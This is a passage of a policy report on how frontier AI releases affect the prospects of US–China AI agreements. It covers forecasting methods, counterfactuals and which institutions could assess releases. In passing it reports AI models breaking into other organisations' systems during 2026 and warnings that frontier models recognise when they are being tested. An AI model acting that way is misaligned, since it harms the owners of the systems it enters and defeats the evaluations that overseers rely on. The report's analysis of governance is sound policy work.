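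That explanation makes the study's result less reassuring. Practical skill is hard to learn from a chatbot, but a better model can give better advice, and the models in the study are now more than a year old. A repeat with 2026 models could well get a different result. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), already judges that language models can provide meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

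Specialised biological models are a separate concern, partly because a high training compute threshold could miss them. In August 2026 *Science* published work by King and colleagues, who used AI trained on natural genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. The viruses could help treat resistant infections, but Inglesby and Hanke wrote in the same issue that the governance to steer this ability safely does not exist, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Developers can leave dangerous data out of training before publishing a biological model's weights. In October 2026 UK AISI found that this works for protein models, but may not last if somebody trains the model further.

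AI has come up in the verification talks mainly as a tool for checking compliance. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI-based verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Malone News that favours the idea, says that American diplomats have since presented specific uses in Geneva. Software could search DNA databases, scientific papers and purchase records for signs of a weapons programme, without inspectors visiting laboratories. This is a notable change, because the United States rejected a verification system in 2001. However, neither the timing nor the content of the proposal suggests that a particular release prompted it, and ordinary progress in AI is enough to explain it.

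Widely released models would let smaller countries do some of this analysis themselves instead of relying on American conclusions. Vaccine research and weapons research leave similar traces, which is an obvious weakness of the method. Malone News demonstrates the method on the origins of COVID-19, concentrating on a laboratory in Wuhan. A system that began with such a case would probably lead to accusations before agreement, and China would have little reason to accept it.

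### Where an effect is documented

| Field | Documented | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Officials say alarm over Mythos Preview prompted the talks that led to a US–China incident channel | Wide access makes attribution harder and weakens the UN norms |
| Cryptography for inspections | A model halved the effective key length of a candidate signature scheme | A party to a treaty could use such a discovery to forge readings |
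| Autonomous weapons | The main opponents' positions have not changed since before ChatGPT | Wider access gives large powers a shared reason to agree |
| Nuclear arms | The US and China reached two understandings on human control, the first well before Mythos Preview | AI tracking makes states less willing to cut arsenals |
| Biological weapons | The US proposed using AI for verification | Greater danger from released models revives the verification talks |

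Only the first row links a particular release to a later government action, and the evidence for that link is officials' own accounts. The row also concerns a new channel between two countries, and creating one is much easier than changing norms that almost 200 states share. Cyber has had the fastest political response partly because a hacking test gives a minister a clear result within days. A comparable demonstration in biology would require a laboratory study that takes months, and nobody could safely run the full test.

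## How could the effect of a release be measured?

To measure a release's effect without relying only on officials' accounts, an assessor would need figures from before and after the release and an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### Six indicators

Governments or researchers already track each of these, at least roughly.

| Indicator | Where the data come from | Main weakness |
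|---|---|---|
| States and firms that hold a given capability | Tests by government institutes and research groups | Misses unreleased models and private copies |
| Months that followers take to catch up | Release dates of models with equal test results | Changes with the choice of test |
| Training compute needed for a fixed capability | Developers' disclosures and outside estimates | Few developers disclose it |
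| Share of relevant chips that inspectors could see | Chip sales, export licences, satellite images | Nobody knows the total |
| Governments' stated positions | Speeches, official accounts of meetings, UN votes | Governments bargain in public |
| Forecast odds of an agreement | Forecasting sites and expert panels | Depends on wording, and often on few people |

An assessor needs a test that defines a capability before counting who holds it, and such tests are still crude. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can significantly change a model's score. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The number of public models that pass is therefore closer to an upper limit than an exact count. Developers' own reports are also incomplete. According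 to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year.

Estimates of the lag between leader and followers vary, and Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead among their open research questions. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about seven months. In June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers earn points for accurate predictions, expected a lead of only about two months on 1 January 2027. Trump told reporters in September that the United States led by "at least a year", and perhaps by two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An assessor should record Trump's figure as well as the other estimates, because a president's willingness to negotiate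 depends on the lead he thinks he has.

The compute needed for a fixed capability falls even when nobody releases anything, so a single measurement is of little use. Scholefield and colleagues report that one proposal is for governments to review compute thresholds at least once a year, while other researchers suggest reviewing them as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a threshold would be out of date by a factor of three after a year, but by only about 1.2 after two months. The assessor would also have to choose which capability to hold fixed. One candidate is perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a basis for limits, although it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

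A release can change which chips inspectors need to see, even though it barely changes how many they can see. A treaty laxer than the one Scher and colleagues drafted might cover only large clusters. Suppose inspectors could see 900,000 of the 950,000 chips in large clusters, or 95 per cent. Developers might then learn from a release how to train dangerous models on medium-sized clusters, which hold another 250,000 chips that inspectors can't see. Inspectors would still see 900,000 chips, but that would be only 75 per cent of the chips they needed to see.

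Stated positions are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to misread. The Korea Times quotes Xi in July calling for AI to stay under human control and opposing any "overstretching" of national security. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's rise. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", on the same day that the two governments announced the incident channel. These statements could support almost any rating of either leader on a scale from hostile to friendly. It would be better to list specific steps, such as a dialogue, an incident line, shared tests and a limit on training, and record whether each government has proposed, accepted, refused or ignored each one.

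### Why one score would mislead

A minister would probably like a single number for a release's effect. Suppose an assessor rates a release on four of the indicators, from −2 (much worse for an agreement) to +2 (much better), and two advisers accept every rating. Adviser A thinks the main obstacle to an agreement is political will and adviser B thinks it is enforcement, so they weight the indicators differently.

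| Indicator | Rating | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Time to catch up | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Visible chips | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stated positions | +2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weighted score | | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The average is zero, which a minister would read as "no effect", although both advisers think the release matters a good deal. They disagree about which obstacle is larger, and the minister needs to know that.

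Adding the indicators together is also wrong because an agreement needs both willing governments and workable verification. Suppose a release raises the chance that governments are willing by ten percentage points and lowers the chance that verification would work from 80 to 50 per cent. If willingness starts at 10 per cent, the chance of having both rises from 8 to 10 per cent. If it starts at 40 per cent, the chance falls from 32 to 25 per cent. The same release would therefore make a treaty more likely if governments were sceptical, but less likely if they were already close to agreeing. The forecast odds also already reflect what forecasters think of the other five indicators, so a total would count those twice.

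### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the release, or with a different kind of release. Usually, someone would have released such a model eventually. If a rival would have released an equal model three months later, the release only brought events forward by three months.

Suppose two governments have a 2 per cent chance each month of reaching an agreement while few companies have an AI capability, and a 1 per cent chance once it has spread.

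| What happens | Chance of an agreement within two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody releases the model | 38.4% |
| A rival releases an equal model after three months | 23.8% |
| The company releases its model now | 21.4% |

The fair comparison is with the second row, which gives a loss of 2.4 points from the release. Comparing with the first row would overstate the loss as 17 points.

Developers often use this reasoning to argue that restraint by one firm is pointless. In the example they would be nearly right, since the firm would lose three months of sales and barely raise the chance of agreement. But the example treats every month alike, and a delay can matter more if it covers a summit. Suppose the two leaders meet during those three months to discuss a draft agreement. The meeting adds a 20 per cent chance of agreement if the capability has not yet spread and 10 per cent if it has. Waiting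 now raises the two-year chance from 29.3 to 39.0 per cent, a gain about four times as large as before. The American and Chinese presidents had four meetings on their calendar for 2026, so a three-month delay that began between the end of June and early December would have covered at least one of them. The Carnegie Endowment judged in May that there will never be a good time for US–China AI diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

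The reply is weaker when there is no draft agreement. By December the United States and China had an incident channel and a promise of unspecified guardrails, and binding limits usually take years to negotiate. A three-month delay in 2026 would probably have done little to make a treaty more likely, though it might have affected what the leaders could announce at their next summit.

The objection also assumes the rival's release date is fixed. A rival may hurry because the first company released, or wait because the first company waited, in which case restraint gains more than three months. Some kinds of release are also easier to replace than others. Mythos Preview had a hosted rival, GPT-5.5, within about five weeks, but a downloadable one, GLM-5.3, only after four months. On those dates, publishing the weights of such a model in April would have changed more than selling access to it.

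The objection applies to good effects too, such as the alarm over Mythos, which another company's model would probably have caused within months. But early alarm can still help. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a report on AI agreements, examines whether governments can become alarmed in time for an agreement to meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. If time is that short, a restricted release that alarms ministers three months sooner could be useful even though a rival's model would have alarmed them later.

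### Event studies and their main flaw

Economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news moved a share price. They compare the price just after the news with the price they would have expected without it. An assessor could do the same with government statements. Two readers who don't know the release date would sort every official statement on AI from the previous 60 days and the following 14 by the steps it supports. The assessor would then subtract any change in a comparison series, such as statements on military crisis lines:

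effect = (AI after − AI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Comparing governments' language on AI with their language on other issues controls for a general improvement in relations. In September 2026, for example, Washington and Beijing also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. If their language on AI had warmed no more than their language on military contacts, a release would explain little of the change.

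It does not remove other news about AI, which was plentiful in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* recounts the two weeks before the Washington summit. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors. On 10 September Anthropic made its own accusations, including that Chinese military users had entered weapons plans into Claude. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea. By the 23rd Bessent had offered talks and incident alerts, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had addressed the Security Council. A 14-day window around a release that month would have included most of these events. A shorter window would help if the measure were a share price, which changes every second, but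 governments may go weeks without saying anything new.

Officials learn about some models from briefings, tests or leaks before release, so part of their reaction comes before the date under study. There have also been too few frontier releases for the effects of coinciding events to average out.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, produce prices that change more often than official positions, but the one market on this subject shows how badly those prices can mislead. Traders on Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* could bet on whether Trump would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May. The price implied a 47 per cent chance on 13 May, as the Beijing summit began, and 8 per cent by 18 May. An event study would attribute this 39-point fall to the summit. But the two presidents agreed at the summit to set up an AI dialogue, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (AI Safety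 in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). By 24 May the price implied a 100 per cent chance, up 94 points from the previous day, while a dispute over how to settle a bet in the same group was pending (Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*).

The prediction market's early price meant little because almost nobody had traded. Only about $150 had been traded when the price stood at 47 per cent. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* records seven traders and a price that fell from 65 to 38 cents in about three hours on a few small bets. The market's rules also counted only a definitive announcement and relied mainly on the Trump administration for confirmation, although Beijing had been clearer than Washington.

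### Expert panels

Structured elicitation is a method for getting careful probability estimates from a group of experts. In the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), each participant studies the question and makes a private estimate. Participants then see and discuss each other's estimates and reasons before making a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy used this protocol to forecast whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. The organisers first gave them data on whether the government or private companies had developed earlier inventions such as the computer and the atomic bomb. A panel on AI releases could start from similar data on weapons tests and the talks that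 followed them.

Expert opinion on a related question can't replace an answer about how releases affect the chances of an agreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 65 per cent of respondents said that a major open-source frontier release, or a coalition of developing countries sharing compute, would spread frontier capabilities, while 43 per cent said that a binding treaty would concentrate them. These answers suggest that releases and treaties would have opposite effects on how widely capabilities spread, but they don't show whether a release makes a treaty less likely.

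Organisers can also misreport what their panel said. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. One question asked participants what share of the panel would later say that reality most resembled a given scenario. A report presented the answers as probabilities that the scenario would happen. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

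### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. To estimate the effect of a release, an assessor would ask each forecaster how likely an agreement is after an open-weight release and after a restricted one, then subtract one probability from the other.

The difference measures the effect of the release only if nothing else differs between the two cases. Suppose that a government has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to sign, that willing governments reach an agreement 20 per cent of the time and unwilling ones 2 per cent, and that releases have no effect. Companies choose a restricted release 80 per cent of the time under a willing government, because it presses them to, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. Agreements will then follow 11.6 per cent of restricted releases and 4.0 per cent of open ones. A perfectly accurate forecaster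 would report this gap of 7.6 points even though the releases had no effect. The forecasting question should therefore specify how the company made its choice, for instance by drawing lots after the government had promised not to intervene.

The same caution applies to large surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. Many things would differ between the two scenarios, so the four-point difference is not the effect of any single decision.

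Only half of a conditional forecast can be checked, because only one of the two conditions occurs. On Metaculus, 11 people put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1 per cent if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5 per cent if it did neither. The ban or forced sale happened and the treaty did not, so Metaculus scored the 1 per cent forecast and cancelled the 5 per cent forecast. The four-point difference between them therefore can't be checked.

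### Existing forecasts and their record

As of June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9 per cent chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Forecasts on related questions have varied more than the actual chances could have.

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Its forecast for 2030 was 19 per cent in July 2025 and, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 16 per cent a month later, from 22 people. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers whether the two countries will have signed such a treaty. In January 2025 its forecast for 2030 was 35 per cent, from 19 people. Some of the difference arises because a state can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it. The small numbers of forecasters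 and the six months between the forecasts may explain the rest.

Forecasters sensibly give weaker commitments higher odds, which suggests that an assessor should ask about several levels of agreement. In Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, 86 forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance to a body with at least three members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. They listed AI disasters as a reason it might happen and American opposition as a reason it might not.

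Small play-money markets are much less useful. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AI development* had a price of 23 per cent for a moratorium by the end of 2033, with few traders. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) had a price of 25 per cent with no traders, while the analysis accompanying the question put the chance at 7 per cent.

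Forecasters have a good record of predicting that such agreements will not happen soon. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022), 80 people gave a 1 per cent chance to a regular US–China dialogue that included emerging technology. The first official AI dialogue took place two years later. The Metaculus treaty forecast for 2025 earned 98.2 points out of a possible 100. But always answering "no treaty" would score about as well, so these results are little evidence of whether forecasters can detect a change of a few percentage points.

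Questions with less obvious answers provide a better test. On Good Judgment Open (2025), forecasters had to say when the United States and China would next reach a trade or export-control agreement. They gave 51 per cent to the earliest period offered, which proved right in June 2025, and 35 per cent to the next. Before the September 2026 summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement unlikely and narrower cooperation possible, and the summit produced only the latter. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, had told Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps were unlikely and might need "some accident or crisis". He was too pessimistic about the result, because the summit produced an incident channel. But the channel followed a summer of break-ins by AI models, so he was perhaps right that it would take a crisis. These are a handful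 of cases, and the RAND initiative, which might have added more, has closed and is now an archive.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 forecasters each give two probabilities for a binding accord on AI by 2028, one assuming an open release and one assuming a restricted release. The average is 6 per cent for the open release and 9 per cent for the restricted one, so the estimated effect of openness is −3 percentage points.

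Forecasters disagree about the effect as well as the odds. For each person, the assessor subtracts the second probability from the first. Suppose that these 25 differences have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 8 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between panels of the same size, is

8 / √25 = 1.6 points.

The 95 per cent interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is −3 ± 3.1 points, or about −6.1 to +0.1. A panel of this size therefore leaves it uncertain whether an open release would lower the chance of an accord or raise it slightly, although a decrease is a much better guess.

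For an estimated effect of one point to be statistically significant, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than one point, which takes (1.96 × 8)² ≈ 246 forecasters. A study with 250 forecasters would detect a true one-point effect only about half the time, because its estimate would often fall slightly below one point. Detecting it four times in five would take about 500.

Having the same people answer both questions makes the estimate more precise. If the assessor instead gave each question to a separate group of 25, and their probabilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 2.8 points instead of 1.6, because some of the gap would come from one group being more pessimistic than the other.

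Adding forecasters does not remove errors they share. They may all read the same few newspapers, or all wrongly assume that a hotline would count as an accord. If such an error is typically 2 points in either direction, adding people beyond the first hundred hardly reduces the total error.

| Forecasters | Standard error, in points | Total error with a typical shared error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
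| 25 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

With a shared error that large, no panel could reliably detect a one-point effect. Recruiting different kinds of people, such as former negotiators, China specialists who read Chinese sources, and engineers at AI companies, should help more than recruiting ten times as many people of the same kind.

The interval also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An assessor can report both the disagreement and the uncertainty by asking each forecaster for a range as well as a single number.

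### What to record before a release

The arms control impact statements of the 1970s were mostly too vague for anyone to check afterwards. To avoid that, an assessor would need to write down the following before the release and keep a dated copy:

- the planned date and kind of release, and the alternatives that the developer seriously considered;
- which rivals would probably release an equal model, when, and with or without the weights;
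- the value of each indicator, and the test or source behind it;
- the summits, votes and other releases already on the calendar for the next few months;
- the wording of each forecast question and the documents that will settle it;
- every forecaster's probabilities and reasons, for each kind of release.

The wording of the forecast question deserves the most care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, Washington suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Anyone reading the forecasts later would need to know this to understand why the question was still open.

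Manifold's question on a shared safety benchmark is a better model, despite its lack of traders. A qualifying US–China statement has to name a specific test framework, or commit to building one and set out its technical details. Cabinet-level officials or their deputies must endorse it, and both governments must publish it together or within 24 hours of each other. Mutual recognition of separate national standards doesn't count. Finke notes that easily verified conditions for relaxing a treaty tend to be less accurate about what matters, and forecast questions have the same problem. Two governments could cooperate closely on testing and never meet Manifold's conditions. Asking about several levels of agreement, from another round of talks to a binding limit, reduces the risk of missing real progress because of one strict definition.

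Forecasts of a treaty will be hard to score even if the questions are well worded. Suppose the true chance is 6 per cent, and one panel says 6 while another says 9. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The better panel would lead by only 0.0009 on average, so telling the two apart would take roughly a thousand independent questions. There will never be a thousand AI treaties to forecast, so panels should also answer questions that settle within months, such as whether a government will propose a new step within 30 days, or whether outsiders will find a rival model equal to the released one by a certain date. The question about the rival model is the most valuable, because the whole estimate of what would have happened without the release depends on when a rival would have caught up.

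## Which institutions could make the assessment, before or after release?

An assessor who writes a dated record before a release has to learn about the model before the public does. Whoever reviews that record some months later can judge it more fairly if they don't answer to the company or the officials who made the decision. No existing institution seems to do either job with international agreements in mind. The most workable arrangement is probably for a government testing institute and a few diplomats to screen releases beforehand, and for legislative auditors or academics to review the important ones about six months later.

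An assessor needs early access to the model, or at least to the test results and the release plan. It needs to know what governments are negotiating and what they might accept. It must be independent enough to report unwelcome findings, and it needs the power to require a response, even if only a letter explaining why the release will go ahead. The arms control impact statements mostly lacked independence and power, because the sponsoring departments shaped their contents and Congress had barred the courts from enforcing the requirement to produce them.

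| Candidate | Early access | Knowledge of diplomacy | Independence | Power to get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Little | None | Can change the release itself |
| CAISSI | If companies agree | Little | Part of the Commerce Department | Little |
| UK AISI | If companies agree | Little | Part of a ministry, but not of an American one | Can warn the prime minister |
| Foreign ministry | No right to it | Most | Has its own policy to defend | Depends on the rest of the government |
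| Auditors under the White House Accord | Probably good | Little | Nobody has settled who chooses them | Report to the company's board |
| UN scientific panel | No right to it | Some | Not tied to one state | None |
| Legislative auditors | After the event | Some | Separate from the executive | Officials have to answer questions |
| Academic groups | No right to it | Varies | Usually good | None |

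### Developers

A developer knows about its release first and can change it most easily. But the safety tests developers propose mostly cover what a model can do, not how foreign governments will react to it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His list did not include effects on international agreements, which a company would struggle to judge anyway. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists things the US government has that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and the ability to coordinate with international partners.

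A company also has a financial interest in the assessment's result. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so postponing a launch now costs outside shareholders money. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had still put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies can evidently accept delay for reasons they think important, but nobody outside can make them count a possible treaty as one.

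Written assessments are not enough by themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi expects that a company could game almost any required risk report, and notes that Anthropic has one framework for a Californian safety law and a separate policy of its own.

Developers are still the best source of facts about a release, such as the planned date, the kinds of release they considered and when they expect rivals to catch up. An assessor could ask for this information in confidence and leave judgements about diplomacy to people who know more about it.

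### CAISSI and UK AISI

CAISI is the US government's main centre for tracking advanced AI. The Institute for Progress lists CAISI's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as bringing AI expertise into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the field, and distributing its findings to shape international standards. Only the work on international standards comes close to diplomacy, and it doesn't require anyone to judge how a release will affect a negotiation. The institute put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it needs at least $84 million a year to do its job properly.

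UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says its work includes testing leading systems before public release and informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments about new capabilities and risks. It also funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. That is more than CAISSI's annual operating budget, though the grants may cover several years.

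Neither institute employs its staff to predict how foreign governments will behave. The British institute's report on AI trends was not intended to make policy recommendations, according to the technology site DIGIT. But the institute can get a minister's attention. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, it warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing that this was highly uncertain. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports that the institute also said in the letter that it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

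The AISI's access to models is less secure than its influence. In April Anthropic let the AISI test Mythos Preview, and the AISI published its findings on the model's hacking ability. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. An assessor that relied on the AISI for early knowledge would have missed that model. Even with access, test results may not be accurate, because frontier models can recognise when somebody is testing them, as Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has warned, Johnson reports.

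Independence is particularly hard for CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls exports of AI chips and, in June 2026, lifted the government's restrictions on two of Anthropic's models. If CAISI assessed the effects of such a restriction, it would be judging its own department's decisions.

### Foreign ministries and arms control bureaus

Diplomats know which proposals are under discussion and what the other side has refused. But the US Secretary of State's legal right to details of government weapons programmes does not cover a model that a private company plans to sell. The Treasury may be better informed than the State Department, because it has led the AI talks with China. But it also helped write November's chip rule, so its officials would not be neutral judges of what harms those talks.

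ACDA's record suggests that an arms control bureau may understate threats to an agreement, though one might expect it to exaggerate them. Its internal analyses were little more critical than the published impact statements. An office that has to cooperate every day with the departments it assesses can become afraid to criticize them, or lose interest in doing so.

A small joint team would avoid some of these weaknesses. Two or three diplomats with security clearance could work inside a testing institute, where they could see results early and ask the engineers what a rival would learn from the release. Britain could try this soon. UK AISI already briefs allied governments, and Burnham has given his AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. The team would still depend on American companies for models, except those Google DeepMind builds in London.

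### The American ban of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Ten days after the order, the administration barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's newly launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

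The ban also covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign partners using the models to defend computer networks. Anthropic responded on 13 June by suspending both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

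The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, which Anthropic offered in early June. The EU lost that access days later. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. An institute in London or Singapore cannot advise its ministers on limiting models it isn't allowed to test.

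There is little evidence of lasting harm to any agreement. Chatham House published its comment two days after the reversal, and its argument rests on likely effects on trust, not on a negotiation that broke down. Washington and Beijing still opened their AI dialogue in September. The case is better evidence of the problems with hurried decisions. The government could get two leading models withdrawn within a day, but it apparently had not worked out which allies would lose access or whether Anthropic could exclude foreigners without excluding everybody. It could have answered both questions by spending a few days consulting the company and the State Department.

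The mistake was also reversible, because Anthropic had not published the weights of either model.

### Audits and pacing laws

After the summer's break-ins by AI models, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from entering other people's systems in unintended ways.

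The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, and its signatories have not said who will choose the auditors or what standards the auditors will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

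These audits concern safety. The auditors would be the wrong people to assess effects on international agreements, although adding that question to their instructions would be easy. They check whether a company's controls work as intended, and no such control determines how Beijing interprets a product launch. The board committee that receives their report also has a duty to the company rather than to the success of a future treaty.

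Amodei's proposals for legislation go further. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for an American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

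- Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release, and would publish serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
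- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

A law like this would help an assessor of international effects because it would provide early access, a body with the power to act, and a fixed point at which the company must hand over information. The assessment could start when a company begins training a model or using it internally. This matters because announcements and accidents during tests can affect foreign governments before any release. The tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Congress could include effects on international agreements under national security, or exclude them by defining national security as a list of technical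 dangers.

Anthropic is voluntarily testing part of Amodei's plan by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research better successors. That is much shorter than the wait he wants in law. According to thezvi, embedded evaluators also have less access than the companies promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Thezvi supports mandatory audits but asks who would audit the companies strictly enough to matter. Others reject the approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control.

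### Reviews after release

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The panel summarises existing research for governments but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue first met in July 2026, with a scientific report on the state of AI to discuss. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

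That invitation suggests that the panel depends on what companies and institutes choose to share. It could not screen a release in advance, but it could publish a yearly summary of research on how releases had affected agreements, and countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing might believe it. Governments could then discuss the findings at the dialogue. The weak point is American participation. Chatham House considers global governance of AI impossible without the United States and its companies, and notes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals.

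Legislative auditors are better at finding out how a decision was made. The GAO did this for the arms control statements in the 1970s, and it could examine what officials knew on 12 June 2026 and whom they consulted. It could see what companies had told the government, but probably not the companies' other files. It would need a partner with diplomatic expertise to judge whether the officials' reasoning was right.

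Parliamentary committees can get answers faster than auditors can. In a letter about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers whether incident reporting was adequate, how confident they were in developers' pre-release tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A committee could also ask how a release had affected a negotiation, though ministers would be less candid in public about ongoing talks.

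Academics and think tanks could make the assessment without official permission, because most evidence about political effects is already public. Chatham House's comment is the closest thing to a review of how the June ban affected diplomacy, and its experts wrote it without privileged access. Outside researchers could also keep the forecasts that assessors record before a release and publish them when the questions close. However, ministers can ignore outside researchers, and a research group that takes money from a developer would lose much of the advantage of being an outsider.

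### The Call for Control and Britain's G20 plan

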